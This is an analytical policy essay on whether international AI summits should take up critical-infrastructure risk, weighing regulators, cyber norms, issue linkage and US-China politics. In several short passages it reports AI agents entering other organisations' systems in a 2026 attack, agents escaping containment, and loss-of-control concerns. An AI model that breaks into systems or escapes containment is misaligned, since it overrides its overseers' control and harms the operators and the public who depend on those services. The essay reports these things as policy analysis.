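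In its review of the crisis exercise it ran at the 2025 Paris summit, the technical agency ANSSI (2025) wrote that growing use of AI brings new cyber security challenges. It presented the exercise as a response to those challenges while France was hosting the summit. The agency also counted 57 press articles and thought they had made more people aware of cyber risks. This suggests that it expected a summit to attract attention that an ordinary exercise would not, though it does not give this as a motive.

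Switzerland's stated aims for the 2027 summit in Geneva are broader. Albert Rösti, whose department covers energy, transport and communications, said in July 2026 that the summit should involve everyone, including developing countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he also wanted closer links between standards, science and practical use. The threats he named were surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. His responsibility for energy might make a session on power grids easier to arrange, but this is an inference. The government has since chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the summit's aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

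India's government said it delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to get as many signatories as possible, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). A host with that aim has an incentive to include something for everyone and to avoid wording that would drive anyone away.

The rest of the explanation is inference. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) reports the complaint that Bletchley concentrated on frontier AI and neglected the disruption AI was already causing in society. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes Paris as a shift from safety towards adoption. Hosts have probably widened the agenda partly to answer such critics and partly to promote their own priorities. But the leaders' texts in Paris and New Delhi still did not include infrastructure. The incidents of 2026 may have done more to interest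 leaders in warnings, because they showed AI agents entering other people's systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in the July attack.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from statements like these, the case for treating infrastructure beside other AI concerns runs as follows:

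1. Governments answer to their citizens for essential services.
2. AI raises the likelihood or the scale of failures in those services.
3. Some of the causes and effects cross borders.
4. International meetings can add something that national rules cannot.
5. Treating infrastructure together with other AI concerns wins more agreement than a separate track would.

Someone who accepts that AI threatens services across borders could still prefer a conference where energy and health ministers discuss only that threat. The only argument against such a conference is the claim about winning agreement.

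The least controversial premise is that governments answer for essential services. People who have had no water for two days expect the government to act, even though private firms run many of these services and one can argue that their owners should bear the cost of failure. By itself, this premise is a stronger argument for national law than for a summit, because each government answers only to its own public.

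### Do ordinary weaknesses matter more?

A harder objection to the claim that AI makes failures more likely or larger is that attackers apparently needed only ordinary weaknesses to sabotage refrigeration at about 700 shops in October. They made cooling units defrost, which spoiled food and caused fires. News that France had accused Iran of the sabotage broke on the day leaders issued the Paris Call, but Open Magazine presents the attack as separate from the Call and mentions no use of AI in it.

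According to Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026), Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, told a panel at the New Delhi summit that cyber attacks increase every year despite more than a decade of negotiations on norms. If leaders had one hour to discuss the security of essential services, sceptics would want them to spend it on passwords and old controllers.

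However, the premise does not depend on AI being the main cause of harm. AI can make failures more likely by helping intruders exploit existing weaknesses in more places. Reliance on AI also creates a risk that better passwords would not reduce, because ten hospitals that depend on one model could all lose it on the same day.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led contributors from several continents in writing *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-led World Internet Conference. They rank risks to critical systems among the three most pressing kinds, alongside crime and unreliable information, and write that all three have already caused real harm "to a considerable extent". But they think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

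The public record does not yet support that ranking for power and water, since it includes no major blackout traced to an AI error. The premise is better supported as a claim about scale, because the CrowdStrike update showed how many organisations one supplier's mistake can disrupt.

### Could sector regulators manage alone?

Sector regulators have a good claim to handle most AI-related vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, since many of their rules apply whatever caused the problem. When a flow reading freezes in one water plant, the cause and the remedy are local, so the problem doesn't need international discussion.

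Other causes are beyond any single regulator's authority. A hospital's AI supplier may be in one country, the data centre in another and the intruder in a third. The Paris Call recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Suppose a Canadian supplier's faulty update stops a Dutch hospital from reading emergency scans for a day. The Dutch regulator would have little power to make the supplier warn its customers in other countries, and could not decide which country's courts should hear a claim for compensation. Both countries signed the Call, but it contains no rule for such a case.

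Regulators also need incident reports to share with each other. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent of them, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. This makes it hard to argue that existing regulators are enough. An international warning channel would also receive few reports at first, because most of these countries could not reliably supply them.

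The premise about borders is true but covers only part of the subject. Loss of skill on a night shift is mostly a domestic matter, even if it happens in fifty countries. An international text should therefore be much shorter than a good national law.

### Have cyber diplomats already covered it?

The UN agreed norms on infrastructure in 2015, so diplomats who work on cyber security may wonder why AI summits should take up the subject. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now warned the New Delhi panel that newcomers to AI diplomacy sometimes do not know about these norms. He also opposed calls for a "digital Geneva Convention", because a demand for new law implies that current law does not apply to digital activity. An AI declaration with a weaker promise on infrastructure than the UN norms could similarly undermine them, since a government could cite whichever text suited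 it.

The older norms deal mainly with deliberate acts, which leaves a gap for accidental failures. Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital, another rights group, told the same panel that the systems for reporting AI incidents and cyber incidents are disconnected, although the risks overlap. A hospital that cannot yet tell whether it is facing an attack or a bad update needs one place to report both. Governments could agree at an AI meeting to use the UN's directory of contacts for this. The agreement would take one paragraph of text and build on the older talks.

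AI meetings also include the companies that make the models. At the G7 summit in Evian, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, Newsday (2026) reports. The Paris Call's signatories, who include OpenAI, agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A small country could use the repository without paying for its own tests. However, the results will mostly concern dangerous capabilities, so a water company won't be able to use them to check whether a model gives accurate information about its pumps.

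Such meetings may not change anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the Security Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, and that responsibility for those risks is hard to establish through existing mechanisms. It recommends recurring briefings and better use of existing tools, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body.

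Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal had less faith in policy. He told the New Delhi panel that incentives matter more, and gave the example of Recall, a Microsoft product that regularly takes screenshots of a user's screen. Microsoft improved it after customers and security experts objected. That kind of pressure works for customers whose business a supplier needs. A utility with 2,000 customers or the health ministry of a small country can exert very little of it.

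International meetings can add useful things such as warnings about faults that involve no attacker, notice before a service stops, and shared evidence. In a meeting transcript published by the United Nations, a speaker described the lack of evidence on AI and cyber operations as a gap that "no single country, no single organization can bridge alone". The speaker presented INTACT, a new network launched by the Paris Peace Forum to address that gap. Meetings can do all of this without the power to punish, which most of them lack.

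### Trading one subject for another

Issue linkage means negotiating several subjects together so that parties with different priorities can all agree. For example, one state might prioritize infrastructure security and want governments to pass on urgent warnings about AI systems supplied from their territory. A second might prioritize development and want a fund to pay for engineers and AI access in poorer countries. A third might worry most about frontier models and want independent tests before their release.

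Each state gains from its favourite item, but the other two burden it, for example by requiring extra staff, money or a longer wait for new models. The units in the table are arbitrary.

| | Warnings | Development fund | Frontier tests | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-first state | +5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Development-first state | −1 | +5 | −2 | +2 |
| Frontier-risk-first state | −2 | −1 | +5 | +2 |

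If the states vote on the items separately, each item loses by two votes to one, but the package passes unanimously because it makes every state two units better off.

The security-first and development-first states could also make a deal without the frontier-risk-first state. With only the warnings and the fund, the security-first state would gain three units and the development-first state four, more than either gets from the full package. A smaller group can do better than a larger one if its members can meet each other's needs. But the frontier-risk-first state may be the main supplier of the AI models in the security-first state's hospitals. Warnings that exclude it might then be worth only one unit to the security-first state instead of five. The security-first state would lose a unit in the smaller deal and would need the larger one.

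The bargain also has to last. Once the fund has paid out, the development-first state could save a unit by stopping its warnings. Annual instalments would give it a reason to keep sending them.

The G7's talks at Evian came closest to a trade of this kind. Leaders discussed regulation, security and access to advanced AI together, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). America's allies wanted dependable access to its models, and America would have gained customers who trusted the supply. The "trusted partners" scheme might have given foreign hospitals and utilities some protection against suddenly losing access. Negotiating cyber norms alone probably wouldn't produce that protection. The scheme remained a proposal, so the talks show only that such a trade is conceivable.

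### When agreement costs nothing

Suppose the security-first state's parliament dislikes the development fund, so the state now loses five units from it instead of two. The package leaves the state one unit worse off, and it refuses to sign. To save the deal, the negotiators replace all three duties with sentences that "recognise the importance" of each subject. No state loses anything under the new text, and each gains half a unit from its favourite item, so all three sign.

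The rescued text has full support, but linking the items contributed nothing to it, because each sentence would also have passed alone. This suggests testing real declarations by asking whether any signatory accepted something it would have refused as a separate item.

The New Delhi summit does badly on this test because the United States appears to have given up little or nothing there. After declining to sign in Paris a year earlier, it endorsed a set of voluntary initiatives in New Delhi. The day before, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

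A broad text can also lose the support of governments whose priorities it omits. The 2025 Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, covered safety alongside sustainable development, innovation and international law, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Britain said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that over-regulation could hold the industry back.

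Narrow texts have sometimes won support. In 2015, the UN's experts agreed on infrastructure norms without negotiating over jobs or access to AI, although they bundled those norms with others on cyber security. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. Seven weeks later, leaders of only nine countries signed the broader Paris Call. The comparison is rough, because the Paris Call also involved companies and went into more detail, and France signed only the later text.

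Discussing infrastructure alongside broader concerns therefore wins more agreement when a commitment would burden some governments and another subject gives them a reason to accept it, but not as a general rule. Sharing a list of emergency contacts takes so little effort that governments could agree to it in any forum. A promise to give foreign hospitals 90 days' notice before cutting off their AI would be a heavy burden on the supplier's government, which would probably want something in return.

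### What to put first

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, puts loss of control first. He told the Security Council in September that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and that the dangers are "real and imminent". He answered the suspicion that such warnings are marketing by saying that independent experts had validated the reports of agents escaping containment. He rejected the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, saying that "the race is not a law of nature", and he wants governments to license frontier AI. The next day, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

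Requiring licences for frontier models could stop a dangerous agent before it reached a power company, but it would do little about the risks from ordinary forecasting software, which may not contain a frontier model.

Pendleton and colleagues start from the services instead, arguing that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than the country can guard against the risks. People who put practical resilience first need not take a position on loss of control, because a hospital that has practised working without AI will cope better with an outage from any cause. Bengio's supporters can fairly answer that manual pumps would be little help against a powerful AI that had escaped control. The two programmes compete mainly for negotiating time and money. They need different staff, since an AI laboratory inspector may not know how pumps work.

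Governments that put access and development first are concerned with a different problem, the lack of AI. According to Engtoft, as reported by Digital Watch, only 34 countries control the world's computing capacity. A health minister in a country with none may think a clinic is worse off without AI than dependent on it. The New Delhi summit was the first in this series held in a developing country, and discussions there covered drug discovery and translation as well as job losses and online abuse. Yet countries that import their AI also have the most to lose if a foreign supplier fails or withdraws. They could ask for access on terms that require suppliers to warn them of failures and give notice before withdrawing, which would be a form of infrastructure protection.

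Critics of the summits doubt that they produce serious commitments on any of these priorities. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry critically, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". In her view, American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build binding ones on them.

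The record partly supports Russell. The Paris Call cites the G7's Hiroshima process and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul as groundwork, so governments do reuse voluntary texts. But the UN's infrastructure norms are still voluntary after eleven years, which suggests that governments can reuse such texts for a long time without creating an obligation.

CeSIA, a French centre that works on preventing major AI risks, wants binding "red lines" and a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* blamed the weakness of the New Delhi text partly on the United States, but argued that other countries could move ahead anyway. Less than nine months later, the Paris Call went ahead without an American signature, although US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's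 Paris Call* (2026), the text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA said it lacked teeth. American opposition therefore cannot be the only obstacle to binding rules. Companies that sign alongside governments have their own reasons to avoid fixed limits.

The nuclear model may suit infrastructure even better than it suits AI laboratories, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's experts visit working power stations. Reviewers from a similar body could watch a night shift run a water plant by hand without needing access to a company's secret AI models.

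### The United States and China

The United States resists giving authority to a global body but cooperates with partners it chooses. At New Delhi it signed a separate declaration with India supporting an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". China prefers wider forums. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang called global AI governance "fragmented" and presented an action plan to coordinate it (Cairns, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

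The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* traces the difference to what each government thinks AI is for. It says China emphasises sovereignty and state-led development and works through the UN, while the United States relies on private enterprise and alliances among democracies. The Atlantic Council is an American think tank and describes China's motives critically, but both countries' conduct at the summits broadly fits its description. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries are moving further apart.

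Some Chinese scholars openly link AI's security risks to unequal access to the technology. *Beyond the AI race*, from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, discusses loss of control, cyber attacks and biological misuse together with unequal access to computing power and talent. It concludes that no country can manage any of these problems alone. Linking them may give Beijing a diplomatic advantage, because it can offer safety talks to rich countries and technology to poor ones as parts of the same policy.

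The leaders of China and the United States agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda at a meeting planned for 24 September in Washington. It also reported that Chinese commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to define their most urgent safety concerns and share research. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had already identified potential common ground. The two countries have so far reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

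Infrastructure is an awkward subject for the two governments because each would treat a list of the other's weak points as useful intelligence. Warnings about faulty models need not contain such a list. If a Chinese model misread the sensors at a Brazilian utility, Beijing could tell every government which version to avoid without naming the plant. A promise never to disrupt each other's power grids would be much harder to keep, since neither side could verify it and both might want the option in a war.

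### One agenda or two tracks

Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative has proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for high-stakes safety and governance and the other for broader questions of public interest. Its main reason is that no other forum deals specifically with frontier AI. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* presents the same split as one option. If the split fails, RUSI suggests a new forum, perhaps drawing on the history of nuclear diplomacy.

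Separate tracks for frontier safety and the public interest would reduce the dilution that critics complain about, but they would also make trades between subjects harder, because a government that wants development money and one that wants frontier tests would be in different negotiations. Infrastructure would also be split between the tracks. An AI agent that breaks into a power company seems to belong with frontier safety, while nurses who lose practice belong with the public interest, yet a hospital has to prepare for both intruders and outages with the same staff and budget.

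Technical agencies could avoid the split by writing a single infrastructure annex that covers attacks, errors and outages. Leaders on either track could endorse it in one sentence. The energy and health officials who are missing from the G7's working groups could help draft it, using the cyber agencies' 2025 Paris advice as a starting point.
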